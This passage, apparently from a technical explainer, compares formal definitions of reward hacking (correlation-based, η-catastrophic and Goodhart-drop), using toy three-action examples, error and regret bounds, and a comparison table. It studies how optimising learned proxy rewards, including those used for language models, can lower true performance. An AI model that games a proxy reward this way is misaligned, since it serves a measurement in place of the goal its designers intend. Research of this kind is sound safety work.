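With the second reference policy, the correlation is almost perfect because the proxy's error concerns an action that the policy rarely takes. With the third, the threshold is so low that even hiding the dirt every time counts as an improvement. The last row is the most awkward for the definition, because the reference policy is the best of the four and optimising the proxy loses the most true return, yet the loss does not count as reward hacking. As a reference policy improves, it drops the obviously bad actions that the proxy scores correctly, which can turn the correlation negative. If A and B are equally likely, this happens once the probability of C falls below 7.4%.

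This could matter for capable language models, which already avoid most obviously bad responses. A reward model may correlate well with quality on a weak model's output but poorly on a strong model's. Designers would then have to measure r again whenever they changed the starting model.

The natural reference policy is the one designers would use if they did not optimise the proxy. It makes the threshold meaningful, and designers can sample its behaviour for experts to judge. Estimating r from these samples avoids the meaningless strings that a uniform sample of a language model's outputs would contain. In the gridworld, however, Laidlaw and colleagues built the reference policy by training on the true reward, which designers normally cannot do. Liu and colleagues also caution that r may be known only approximately and that no principled method exists for choosing its value during training.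 They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return, so their values, from 0.3 in traffic control to 0.9 in glucose monitoring, are training settings rather than measured correlations.

Marklund and colleagues object that falling below the reference policy need not be harmful, because that policy may be very good, and that a single threshold does not distinguish a slight loss from a disaster. The five checks illustrate the second objection. The definition counts the results in both traffic control and the gridworld as reward hacking, though the losses differed greatly. In traffic control, the true return lost to hacking was about 41 times what training on the true reward gained over the reference policy. In the gridworld, it was only 1.3 times as much.

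Marklund and colleagues propose a scale with two fixed points. The *baseline value* is the true return if nobody deploys the system. The *orthogonal value* is the true return of a very simple course of events that is unrelated to human preferences, such as drawing every state at random. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

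Their example is a grid in which people gradually move the state towards something they value. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system that reduces the value to 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that breaks a vase also falls below the baseline, but only slightly, so its score on this scale is close to 0.

A policy can hack the reward relative to the reference policy and still have a true return above the baseline value. In the three-action example, C means doing nothing, so the baseline value, the true return without the robot, is 0. "Always B" has a higher true return than that, even though it hacks the reward relative to the uniform policy. "Always C" could not replace the uniform policy as the reference in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because both rewards are constant under it and r is therefore undefined.

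A uniform random reference policy can set a high or a low threshold, depending on the environment. Marklund and colleagues point out that random actions would hardly change the world in the building game Minecraft but could do great damage in other environments.

### Low error does not ensure low regret

Many proxies come from fitting a model to human judgements, and the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues covers them well. They prove that if the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most εσ₀², with ε below 1, then r is at least 1 − ε. Their argument in fact supports a stronger bound. Expanding the squared error gives

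2 r σ₀ σ₁ ≥ (1 − ε)σ₀² + σ₁²

The right side is at least 2√(1 − ε) σ₀σ₁, because the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. Therefore r ≥ √(1 − ε). If the error is half the variance, this guarantees a correlation of at least 0.71, whereas the published bound gives 0.5.

However, a high correlation does not limit the harm from optimisation. Fluri and colleagues (2025) state the general conclusion in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". A policy's regret is the best possible true return minus the policy's own true return. According to Marklund and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues normalise regret by the gap between the best and worst returns.

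The three-action example shows why low error is not enough. Suppose B makes up only 0.1% of the data, and A and C are equally common in the rest. A learned reward is exactly right for A and C but assigns B 1.1 instead of 0.2. Its mean squared error is 0.001 × 0.9² = 0.00081, about 0.3% of the variance of the true reward, and r is at least 0.998. Optimising it still leads to "always B", which has a normalised regret of 0.80 and a true return of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the policy that produced the data. A test set of 500 examples would have about a 61% chance of containing no instance of B.

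If B were ten times rarer, the error would be ten times smaller and the regret would be the same, so no positive level of error is low enough for every data distribution. A sufficiently low error does help when the distribution is fixed and covers every state-action pair. If each pair has probability at least δ in the data, no single error can exceed √(MSE/δ), where MSE is the mean squared error. By Wentworth's argument for proxies that are accurate everywhere, the regret before normalisation is then at most 2√(MSE/δ).

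With δ = 0.001, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 this way requires a mean squared error below 0.0000025. For a language model, δ is so small that the guarantee has no practical value. If the data never include some pairs, there is no guarantee. Liu and colleagues note that correlation likewise doesn't constrain rewards where the reference policy never goes, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

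*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, attributes the difficulty to developers estimating the objective from data before optimising it. The optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs the data may not represent.

### The definitions compared

The definitions overlap, but none can replace the others. If both rewards are non-trivial, every hackable proxy in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues also forms a hackable pair with the true reward on the set of all policies. If the pair were unhackable, the two rewards would rank policies identically, so an optimal policy for the proxy could not be worse than the reference policy under the true reward. The converse is false. A Goodhart drop can occur with or without reward hacking.

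In the table below, training follows steepest ascent from the reference policy, which is uniform except in the fourth row. Rewards are listed in the order A, B, C for the three-action cases and a, b, forced action for the two-step cases.

| Proxy and true rewards | r | Unhackable on all policies? | Goodhart drop? | Reward hacking after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.50 | No | Yes | Yes |
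| (0.8, 1, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0) | 0.83 | No | Yes | No |
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.65 | No | No, rises to 0.60 | No, but the proxy is hackable |
| (0.8, 1, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0), reference policy takes C 1% of the time | −0.64 | No | Yes, after a very small rise | No, not an r-correlated proxy |
| (0.1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) | −0.24 | No | No, falls throughout | No, not an r-correlated proxy |
| (9, 11, −10) and (11, 9, −10) | 0.99 | No | No, falls throughout | Yes |
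| The same task after shaping: (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) | −1 | No | No, falls throughout | No, not an r-correlated proxy |
| (−9, −11, 10) and (11, 9, −10) | −0.99 | Yes | No, rises throughout | No, not an r-correlated proxy |
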